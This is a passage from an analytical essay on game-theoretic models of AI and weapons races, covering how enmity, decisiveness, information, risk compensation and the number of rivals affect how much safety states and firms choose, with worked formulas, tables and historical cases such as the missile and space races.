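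The chance of survival in the example depends on safety's share of the budget, so it falls from 90% to 75% despite the extra spending. Suppose instead that the hazard is a single technical problem that 100 units of safety work would solve, and that the chance of survival rises in proportion to that work. With the same division of the budget, it would rise from 90% to 97.5%. However, the states might divide the budget differently, because a different hazard would change their incentives.

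Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of doom once it arrives, depending on the number of firms. With few competitors, firms with more resources can increase both safety and speed, according to the University of Chicago account.

### Whose safety counts

The worked example averages the two states' safety shares. Economists similarly used to assume that the amount of a public good available to everyone is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three possibilities with a city whose safety might depend on the combined work of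 everyone who builds its wall, on the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

Perhaps only the winner's safety matters in an AI race. Roussel and colleagues assume this in their model of a race to superintelligence, where the winner's safety policy determines the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Polborn (2025) points out in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that a 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues has the same feature, because every other team stops once one succeeds. The assumption suits a race that ends with a single dominant system, but it ignores accidents the losers cause before it ends.

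In the worked example, counting only the winner's safety changes the capability share to η*m*/(η*m* + 2). With η and *m* both at 1, states spend a third of the budget on capability, compared with half under the average rule. They put more into safety because their own negligence now causes damage only when they win, which is when they have most to lose.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a variation in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI. The shared risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a constant rate whatever the firms do, so the leader can reduce the risk only by slowing down. The trailing firm adds no risk until it takes the lead.

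The average rule fits harms that accumulate across many systems, such as repeated military software failures on both sides. It may also fit safety research that rivals share, since each side's work helps both.

The weakest-link rule applies when any one system could cause the disaster, for example by escaping its developer's control. Without a contest, this rule favours safety. Hirshleifer found that it considerably reduces the undersupply of public goods, and Varian shows that identical parties can reach the level they would have chosen together. No party can rely on another's effort, because a party that does less lowers everyone's protection by the full amount. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people are often unusually unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

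*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in the laboratory by having people contribute in turn under different rules. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot. But the experiments concerned public goods, not contests. A state that cuts safety may win an AI race, whereas neighbours who share a dyke win no prize for leaving their own section low.

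A contest removes much of the advantage of the weakest-link rule, as Polborn shows for rivals who choose how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. In the worked example with η and *m* at 1, every capability share from a third to the whole budget is an equilibrium if both states choose it. A state that is more careful than its rival lowers its own chance of winning without making a disaster less likely, so it matches any rival that spends more than a third of its budget on capability. Mutual suspicion can be enough to keep both states reckless.

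The next table compares the three rules at *m* = 1.

| Whose safety counts | Capability share at η = 0.2 | At η = 0.5 | At η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's | 9% | 20% | 33% |
| The average of both | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| The less safe state's | 5% to 100% | 14% to 100% | 33% to 100% |

Real hazards may fall between these rules. In a correction to his article on public goods, Hirshleifer (1985) described intermediate cases that rank contributions from smallest to largest and give each its own weight. If the less safe state's share gets a weight of three quarters and the safer state's share a quarter, with η and *m* at 1, the possible equilibria have capability shares from 40% to 67%. Even a modest weight on the safer state's efforts rules out the equilibrium in which neither state spends anything on safety.

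Engineers make a similar distinction between systems that fail when any part fails and systems with a backup. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, showed that the people responsible for different parts of either kind of system can come into conflict over who should pay to reduce the risk. A published method for controlling AI could act as a backup if it protected every developer who used it. Hirshleifer's best-shot rule would then apply, and one state could leave all the safety work to the other. With η and *m* at 1, the worked example has an equilibrium in which one state spends its whole budget on capability, while the other puts 59% of its budget into safety and wins only 29% of the time.

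## How enmity, decisiveness and knowledge of the rival change safety choices

The two states in the worked example knew everything about each other, including that they were equal. Real governments have to guess how far a rival has got, and may be unsure of their own position. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowing your own progress and your rivals' affects safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it.

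### What each team knows

In this race, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu). The team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the worked example, a team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely and 0 in a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than reducing safety, because giving up all safety adds only one point to a team's score.

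Suppose first that two teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each unit of that chance is worth η*s*. The cut also adds a risk of ε to the half of all races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(2η). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

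A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

If both capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage its rival. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and keeps a safety level of *s*. To catch up, the rival must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − η)*s*. The rival stops trying to catch up when winning and losing are worth the same, which happens at *s* = Δ/η. With η at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 lets the leader keep a safety level of 60%, while a leader that is barely ahead keeps almost none.

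The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two pairs of values.

| What two teams know | Risk of disaster if η = 1 and μ = 2 | If η = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. Armstrong and colleagues call the teams' knowledge an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when people learn it. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the other values. With private knowledge, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, because a strong team would win and be careful. With public knowledge, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close in capability. When μ is 2, both teams fall below half a point of capability only 6% of the time, but they are within half a point of each other 44% of the time.

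### A race between states

In this model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with a contest in which a lead only improves the odds. Their players are two states that race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon. Each has a capability *x* and a safety level *s*, and its performance is *y* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

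*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[*m*(*y*₂ − *y*₁)])

This is the logistic form of the contest success function, with decisiveness *m* in place of *k*. Suppose two states have equal capabilities, and one abandons all safety while the other maintains complete safety. The reckless state wins 73% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 4. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

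For now, only the winner's safety counts. State 1's expected payoff is therefore

*V*₁ = *s*₁*p*₁ + (1 − η)*s*₂*p*₂

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a government couldn't tell how much closer to a bomb extra spending would bring it. By 1942, further research had made the race more decisive by narrowing the range enough for American scientists to forecast when they would finish.

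A more decisive race is more dangerous across most of the values examined. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, uncertainty about whether anyone can build it makes a pause rational under more conditions, since a state that cuts corners may gain nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk for this reason. A correct belief that progress is certain would raise the risk just as much.

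### The threshold

The states' best choices follow from the same kind of balance as in the earlier models. Cutting safety by a small unit raises state 1's chance of winning by *m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ units. Each unit of probability is worth the difference between winning and losing, which is *s*₁ − (1 − η)*s*₂. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if state 1 wins, at a cost of *p*₁. At the best choice, the gain equals the cost:

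*m* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*s*₁ − (1 − η)*s*₂] = *p*₁

If the states have equal capabilities and both know it, they choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. The condition becomes η*ms*/2 = 1. Since safety cannot exceed 1, each state chooses

*s* = min(1, 2/η*m*)

where "min" means the smaller of the two values and 2/η*m* means 2 divided by the product of η and *m*. This agrees with what Emery-Xu and colleagues found for public information. As *m* grows without limit, they show, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and Δ/η, which is zero for equal states. The formula above also falls to zero. As *m* approaches zero, both approaches give complete safety.

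When *m* is 4, the formula gives complete safety if enmity is 0.5 and a safety level of one half if enmity is 1. The next table gives results for other values.

| Enmity (η) | Safety at *m* = 2 | At *m* = 4 | At *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 20% |

Crowding out starts only when η*m* exceeds 2. A completely safe state keeps its starting capability and an even chance of winning. Its first small cut in safety raises that chance by *m*/4 per unit of safety given up. This gain is worth η*m*/4 to the state, and the lost safety is worth one half, so the state won't make the cut if η*m*/4 is less than one half. In the ratio-form example of the previous section, by contrast, any enmity above zero reduced safety, because a state that spent nothing on capability lost to any rival that spent something.

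A threat can therefore grow for a long time without affecting safety, then start to reduce it quickly. With *m* at 4, raising enmity from 0.1 to 0.5 has no effect, but raising it to 0.6 lowers safety from 100% to 83%. Beyond the threshold, doubling either enmity or decisiveness halves safety. This complicates any test of the crowding-out claim. A government that kept its precautions as a rivalry worsened may have been below the threshold, and its record would then be weak evidence of what it would do in a worse rivalry.

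### Intelligence about a rival's capability

States rarely know that they are equal. If *m* is 4 and η is 1, two equal states run a 50% risk of disaster. If both know that one is a full point ahead, their best choices give a risk of about 15%, mostly because the leader can be completely safe and still expect to win 78% of the time. The race therefore eases when states learn that the gap between them is large and intensifies when they learn that it is small. The laboratory director in the opening example was reacting to news of a close rival.

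Whether good intelligence makes states safer depends on which kind of news is more common and how strongly states react to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases as Armstrong and colleagues. They prove that a race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own (private knowledge). They regard total ignorance as a limiting case, because a state usually has some idea of its own progress. The more realistic choice is between private knowledge and public knowledge, in which states also know their rivals' capabilities. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

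The reversal comes from states that know they are close in capability. In a very decisive race, they cut safety drastically because a tiny lead settles the outcome. As luck matters more, a small lead helps much less, and both states quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability react more slowly, because a weak state still can't tell whether its rival is even weaker and so keeps taking risks.

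High decisiveness makes public knowledge more dangerous only in some races. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas cover the extreme case where the better performer always wins. At the values of enmity and μ that Emery-Xu and colleagues used, these formulas give a risk of 49.5% with either kind of knowledge, so the disadvantage of public knowledge almost disappears again at this extreme. In the second column of the table on what teams know, public knowledge is safer even in this extreme case. A government deciding whether to reveal its progress would need to know the decisiveness of the race, the enmity between the rivals and the likely spread of their capabilities, none of which it could measure well.

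Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with four historical cases:

| What states knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public information | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a truthful Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. Their own figures cast doubt on this, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965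 and so built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

The space race fits better. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme little priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried, had a failed test launch that December and reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa is a weaker example. It built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race, but it had no close competitor that might have raced if it had known about the weapons.

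The treaty case depends on most states knowing that they were far behind the nuclear powers and accepting help with civilian technology instead of pursuing weapons. That help also changed their incentives, so the gap alone doesn't explain their choice. None of the four cases includes a measure of safety spending, and the researchers chose them to illustrate the model. The cases show that beliefs about a rival can change the pace of a weapons programme, but they don't support the model's full claim.

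### Watching a rival slow down

In both race models, each side chooses its safety level once. It can't watch its rival and respond, as states do with the help of intelligence services. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch and respond to each other. Each develops its technology at full speed until it decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it ends when both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the players could also be states.

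If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development ends no later than the point where the risk of going further is as large as the percentage gain in profit from continuing alone. For example, if another year of development would raise profits by 20%, the firm stops once that year carries a risk of about 20%. It can stop safely because its rival will see this and stop too.

Poor information removes that assurance. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection rules these out, but then each firm prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If each firm also suspects that its rival might be the type that never stops, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless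 racing are both equilibria. Faster detection can at first eliminate the immediate-stopping equilibrium, because a firm then loses little by waiting for confirmation, but still faster detection restores it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore call transparency "double-edged".

Fudenberg and Koh find a clearer benefit in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can slow down and speed up again. Pacing means advancing no faster than the safety threshold moves. In one version, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. If the threshold moves at half of the firms' top speed and deployment takes six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When the danger is low, firms cannot hold each other to a slower pace, however quickly they find out about a rival's advances. When the danger is moderate, they can do so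 only if the delay in finding out is short enough, and when it is high, they can do so whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the firms could shorten this delay.

These results are consistent with the information hazard, because a longer race gives states another use for the information. In a race with one decision, a state can use what it knows about its rival to judge whether cutting corners could win. In a longer race, it can also see whether the rival is holding back, which makes holding back less risky. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival had slowed down would probably also reveal how close it was, so a government might have to accept the information hazard to get that reassurance.

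A state may also be unsure what its rival would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of signalling between states to this problem. In its model, one state may gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, and only that state knows whether it would prefer to use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. In the race model's terms, the other state doesn't know how much enmity it should feel.

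Suppose two equal states think it equally likely that η is 0.2 or 1. They act as though it were 0.6, and with *m* at 4 they choose a safety level of 83%. If both then learn that η is 0.2, they choose complete safety, but if they learn that it is 1, safety falls to 50%. The average of the two outcomes is 75%, so learning the truth lowers safety on average. This happens because safety can't exceed 100%, which limits the gain from learning that η is low. If both possible values were above the threshold below which states choose complete safety, learning the truth would raise average safety instead.

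### When the loser's safety also counts

A state that loses the race may still have run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by giving the winner's safety a weight of γ (gamma), between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. Overall safety when state 1 wins is then γ*s*₁ + (1 − γ)*s*₂. For equal states with public capabilities, the threshold formula becomes

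*s* = min(1, 2[1 − η(1 − γ)]/η*m*)

With *m* at 4, equal weights lower safety from 50% to 25% when enmity (η) is 1, and from 100% to 75% when it is 0.5. Crowding out also begins at an enmity of 0.4 instead of 0.5. This happens because part of each state's caution now protects the rival's victory, which a hostile state values little. The average rule had the same effect in the previous section's example.

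Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when states know only their own capabilities, moderately strong states become the most reckless. These states win more often than weak ones, so their recklessness does more damage. In their simulations with public information, the danger rises fastest when the race is decisive and both sides' safety matters. Even modest enmity can then bring the risk close to its maximum.

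### Governments that fear disaster more

In the models so far, every state gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let this payoff differ between states, assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. They base this on research showing that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is indirect evidence about how governments treat a risky technology.

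If both states value a disaster at *d* instead of 0, equal states with public capabilities choose *s* = min(1, 2(1 − *d*)/η*m*). With *m* at 4 and η at 1, a disaster payoff of −0.5 raises safety from 50% to 75%. If only one state has that payoff and its rival still values disaster at 0, the first state's safety is only about 63%. The rival now has a better chance of winning and therefore more to lose, so it raises its safety from 50% to 57%, a smaller change than the first state's drop from 75%.

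Under the same formula, the outcome depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity. If a disaster has a payoff of −1, with *m* at 4 and η at 1, both states return to complete safety. Roussel and colleagues likewise base their case for a pause on the assumption that a disaster can be worse than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that teams hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave it out of their model.

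### Other assumptions behind the results

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a payoff of 0 for everyone also means that a disaster harms all sides equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the fear that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, which would have harmed everyone. Their example of an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory fits less well, because the leak killed people in Sverdlovsk but not in the United States.

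If a disaster instead harms only the state that causes it, and the loser gets 1 − η whether or not one occurs, equal states choose a safety level of 1 − η + 2/*m*, up to complete safety. Safety still becomes incomplete once η*m* exceeds 2, but it falls more slowly beyond that point. With *m* at 10 and η at 0.5, safety is 70% instead of 40%, because the loser now gets something even if the winner is careless. At maximum enmity, the change makes no difference.

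Assuming a single prize probably exaggerates the danger in many races. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union still got one when it followed in 1953. If a late finisher gets most of the benefit, losing does less harm and enmity is lower. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms earn profits throughout and there is no single prize, yet endless racing is still an equilibrium unless the danger is high. A state or firm that gains from every step ahead of its rival therefore has an incentive to race even without a single prize.

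Both models also assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, however much safety a state already has. If it reduced performance by only half a unit, the threshold would double to η*m* = 4. If the first precautions reduced performance only slightly and later ones reduced it much more, states under pressure would tend to keep the first ones. With the constant reduction that the models assume, safety can fall to zero.

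Finally, the model fixes each state's capability before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that technology races are usually too short for states to enlarge their budgets much, but their own examples suggest otherwise. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. If both rivals expand equally, their safety levels don't change, because only the gap between their capabilities affects the odds. But *s* measures a state's caution by how much performance it gives up, not by how much it spends, so the model can predict that a threatened state will take more risks even as it spends more on safety research.

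## Leaders, laggards and the number of rivals

In those races, a state that starts behind can improve its chances only by giving up safety, whereas a real laggard could also keep working and hope to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn as the race goes on, so the model can show whether the leader or the laggard cuts safety first.

### Deploy now or wait

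Each state's knowledge of a new military technology can be at one of three levels. At the end of every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so the laggard can catch up with the leader by luck. At the start of the next period, both states see where they stand and decide whether to deploy the technology or wait.

A state at level one can deploy only its most capable version, which is both weak and risky. A state at level two can deploy the most capable version it can build, or an older one that is weaker but better understood. A state at level three has mastered the technology and can win without risking a disaster. States therefore gain safety by waiting or by accepting less power, not by spending money.

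A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy, the more capable version acts first, and the other acts only if the first fails. A state loses nothing if it wins, η (enmity) if its rival wins, and 1 in a disaster. These are the payoffs of the earlier race models with 1 subtracted from each, and both states still prefer defeat to disaster.

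A short calculation shows when deploying is worth the risk. Let *v* be the loss that a state expects if it waits. Let *a* be the chance that deploying ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, and *b* the chance that it ends in disaster. If the state deploys, it expects to lose *b* from disasters, and with probability 1 − *a* nothing happens and it still expects to lose *v*. Deploying is better if *b* + (1 − *a*)*v* is less than *v*, which simplifies to

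*av* > *b*

A laggard that waits will probably lose, so its *v* is close to η. If two equal states both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its *v* is η/2.

In one illustration by Stafford and colleagues, each attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster if a state uses its most capable version of the technology and 1% if it uses an older one. The table shows how the states behave if level-one technology, the only kind the laggard has, gives each attempt a 14% chance of ending the race.

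| Enmity (η) | Laggard at level one | Two states level at level two | Safer situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Waits | Both wait | No risk in either |
| 0.14 to about 0.8 | Waits | Both deploy the older version | Laggard stays behind |
| Above about 0.8 | Deploys | Both deploy the older version | Laggard catches up |

At moderate enmity, the laggard would rather risk defeat than accept an 11% chance of disaster, but it accepts that chance once enmity is high enough. If it caught up, it could get the same performance with a 1% risk of disaster, so it would become more careful.

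A laggard that is too far behind gives up, however hostile it is. If its technology had only a 12% chance of ending the race, it would gamble only if enmity exceeded 0.9, and at 11% or less any attempt would end in failure or disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who has fallen behind but could still win by cutting a corner. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking.

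A laggard's gamble can also make the leader less careful. A leader that would otherwise have waited or used the older version may deploy its most capable version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but the model's main results still hold in that case. As an example of such harm, Stafford and colleagues cite the Second World War, when the American military moved quickly from biplanes to jets and aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. They don't say how many would have died with a slower change.

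In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, races become more dangerous when states know that they are close. A more capable state performs better in these models, but it must give up as much performance as any other state to reach a given level of safety. The model of Stafford and colleagues differs because knowledge also makes any given level of performance safer, so a state that catches up has less need to gamble.

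This complicates the case for holding a rival back, for example with American export controls on advanced chips. Such controls could make a hostile rival reckless if they left it slightly behind, or make it give up if they left it far behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against choosing policy on this basis alone and suggest reducing enmity instead, which never increases the risk in their model.

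The model leaves out budgets, because it assumes that knowledge grows at the same rate whatever a state spends. Stafford and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a state can't easily shift a large share of its resources to research, and they found hardly any historical cases in which research alone made a race unaffordable. If they are right, threats are more likely to speed up deployment than to use up the money for safety research.

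### When better safety methods increase the risk

A method that makes the most capable version of an AI system safer lowers the risk of each deployment, but it can also lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have left alone. Taking more risk because a technology has become safer is called risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm.

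Stafford and colleagues calculate the overall risk of disaster for a race that starts with one state ahead. Each state has a one in four chance of learning something new each period. An attempt with level-one technology has a 50% chance of ending the race, and an attempt with level-two technology has a 95% chance. The next table applies their model to different risks of disaster from level-two technology, while the risk from level-one technology is 5% in every case. Where the model has several equilibria, the table shows the safest one, following Stafford and colleagues.

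| Risk per attempt with the most capable version | Overall risk of disaster at η = 0.3 | At η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is 0.3 and the most capable version has a 25% risk, the leader and the laggard both wait rather than use it, and if they draw level they deploy the older version. If researchers cut the 25% risk to 15%, both states start to use their most capable versions at every stage, and the overall risk rises from 4% to 16%. Even a cut to 6% would leave the race more dangerous than it was before the research.

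With enmity at 0.6, the same cut from 25% to 15% lowers the overall risk from 27% to 16%, because both states were already using their most capable versions. Better methods reliably reduce the overall risk once states have no more caution to give up, and more hostile states reach that point sooner. But at this level of enmity, a method that cut the risk from 40% to 25% would raise the overall risk from 8% to 27%.

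Autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. Stafford and colleagues observe that major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly for fear of civilian deaths and accidental escalation. A partial improvement in safety could persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to field, even though serious dangers remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead.

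The argument applies to methods that make hasty deployment safer, but progress in safety can also make waiting more attractive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause until a rising safety threshold catches up with them. Faster safety progress shortens these pauses, which makes restraint easier to sustain. It doesn't guarantee restraint, because an equilibrium in which both firms always race can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The laggard adds to the pressure here too, since a firm that is behind always races, even in the equilibrium where the leader pauses.

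Because of risk compensation, more safety research isn't always evidence of more safety. A government under threat might fund a great deal of safety research to deploy a system sooner.

### Why a third rival might reduce the pressure

Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns with three states. A single leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the older technology works well. They suspect that extra states make a close race more dangerous, because each has less hope of being first to a technology that is both safe and effective.

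Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, *N* players each choose how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology more powerful, and its chance of winning depends on its power relative to the others' (the ratio form of the contest success function). A catastrophe occurs if the loosest player passes an unknown limit. Because only the loosest player's choice affects this risk (the weakest-link rule), all players choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium where they don't randomise.

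The winner gets π, the losers get 0 and everyone gets −1 in a catastrophe, so π measures the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending mankind, which corresponds to a π of zero. He nevertheless agreed to continue once calculations put the chance of igniting the atmosphere slightly below three in a million. Polborn calls that degree of precision "pure fantasy".

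The gap between winning and losing is π in Polborn's model and η, the enmity, in the race models. The gap between losing and disaster is 1 in Polborn's model and 1 − η in the race models. Setting the ratios of these gaps equal gives π = η/(1 − η), so a π of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

Suppose that all *N* players have the same restrictions and one of them loosens its own by 1%. Its chance of winning starts at 1/*N* and rises by *m*(*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points. Each unit of probability is worth π if everybody survives. The move also lowers the chance of survival by ε per cent, where ε is the survival elasticity, or the percentage fall in survival for each 1% of loosening. A catastrophe costs the player 1 plus the π/*N* it could otherwise expect to win. The restrictions can hold only if the gain is no larger than the loss:

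*m*(*N* − 1)π / *N*² ≤ ε(1 + π/*N*)

Dividing both sides by 1 + π/*N* gives

*m*(*N* − 1)π / [*N*(*N* + π)] ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the competitive pressure to loosen restrictions. It is *m*π/[2(2 + π)] with two players and 2*m*π/[3(3 + π)] with three. The pressure is greater with two players only if 3(3 + π) exceeds 4(2 + π), which requires π to be below 1.

With *m* at 1 and π at 0.2, the pressure is 0.045 with two players and 0.042 with three. With π at 4, it rises from 0.333 with two players to 0.381 with three. The pressure peaks at three players for any π between 1 and 5. Past the peak, each extra player reduces the pressure, because a small advantage is less likely to put one player ahead of all the others. With π at 4, six players create exactly as much pressure as two.

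Polborn states in his abstract, without limiting the size of the prize, that additional players reduce recklessness, and he repeats the point in his conclusion. The proposition behind both statements covers only prizes up to π = 1. Polborn considers this restriction mild because a player with π = 1 would be willing to toss a coin between the prize and a catastrophe, and almost nobody would accept that bet if the catastrophe were human extinction.

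The defence is persuasive for extinction but weaker for lesser disasters. Polborn also applies the model to these, such as AI destroying most traditional jobs very quickly, and a government might well accept a 50% chance of that to avoid defeat by an enemy. The rule that two is the worst number of rivals fails once enmity exceeds 0.5.

His result also assumes that the highest π stays the same as players are added. Only the player who most wants to win determines how strict the restrictions can be, so an entrant who wants to win more than the existing players can make the race much worse. A larger group is more likely to contain such a player. If a third player with a π of 4 joins two players with a π of 0.2, the pressure rises from 0.045 to 0.381.

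Decisiveness can matter more than the prize or the number of players. Polborn gives an example in which the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. With two players and a prize (π) of only 0.1, his formula gives a 7% risk of catastrophe if decisiveness (*m*) is 3 and a 42% risk if it is 30.

### Why more firms might make the race worse

A year later, Polborn, Bueno de Mesquita and a third co-author found that more firms make a race to AGI more dangerous. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and show that when more firms share them, a larger portion goes to speed. Total speed and the probability of doom once AGI arrives both increase. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as others enter.

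The two results probably disagree in part because they rest on different assumptions about whose carelessness causes the disaster. In Polborn's model, a player that makes its restrictions looser than everyone else's endangers itself whether or not it wins. In a race that ends when one firm reaches AGI, a firm's own precautions matter only if it gets there first. More rivals make that less likely, so the firm has less reason to be careful.

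A small change to Polborn's model isolates this effect. Suppose that only the winner's restrictions determine the risk. A player's loosening now causes a catastrophe only if that player wins, which happens with probability 1/*N*, but the catastrophe then costs it the whole prize as well as its survival. The loss side of the condition becomes ε(1 + π)/*N*, and the pressure becomes

*m*(*N* − 1)π / [*N*(1 + π)] = η*m*(*N* − 1)/*N*

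This always increases with the number of players. With two players it is η*m*/2, the same quantity that set the threshold in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race. The table compares the two assumptions at *m* = 1, again with risk proportional to how loose the restrictions are.

| Number of players | Least careful player sets the risk, π = 0.2 | Same, π = 4 | Winner sets the risk, π = 0.2 | Same, π = 4 |
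|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3% | 25.0% | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 27.6% | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 20.5% | 13.0% | 41.9% |

The figures for the least careful player describe the best equilibrium, but everyone abandoning all restrictions is also an equilibrium in that case. The comparison therefore makes Polborn's assumption look better than it should. He notes that players could avoid the worse equilibria if they moved one after another.

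The other important assumption is about where a new competitor's resources come from. Polborn's players use no resources on restrictions, and a new player takes none from the others. When firms share a fixed pool, each new firm leaves the rest with less. For example, in an industry with 120 researchers, a firm's chance of winning might depend on how many it assigns to speed, and the chance of avoiding doom might be proportional to how many the winner assigns to safety. With π at 0.2 and *m* at 1, two firms of 60 would each assign about 55 researchers to safety, while three firms of 40 would each assign 36. The industry's total for speed would rise only from about nine researchers to 12, but the winner would have a third fewer people working on safety.

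This example assumes that firms don't share their safety research. If they did, the 108 safety researchers in the three-firm industry might protect everyone almost as well as the 111 in the other. The example also assumes that the pool is fixed. Its result therefore fits a start-up that hires an American lab's researchers, and so mostly divides the world's existing AI resources, better than it fits a Chinese lab with its own chips, which adds to them.

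### The critical market size

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race despite a negative expected value only when their number exceeds a critical threshold.

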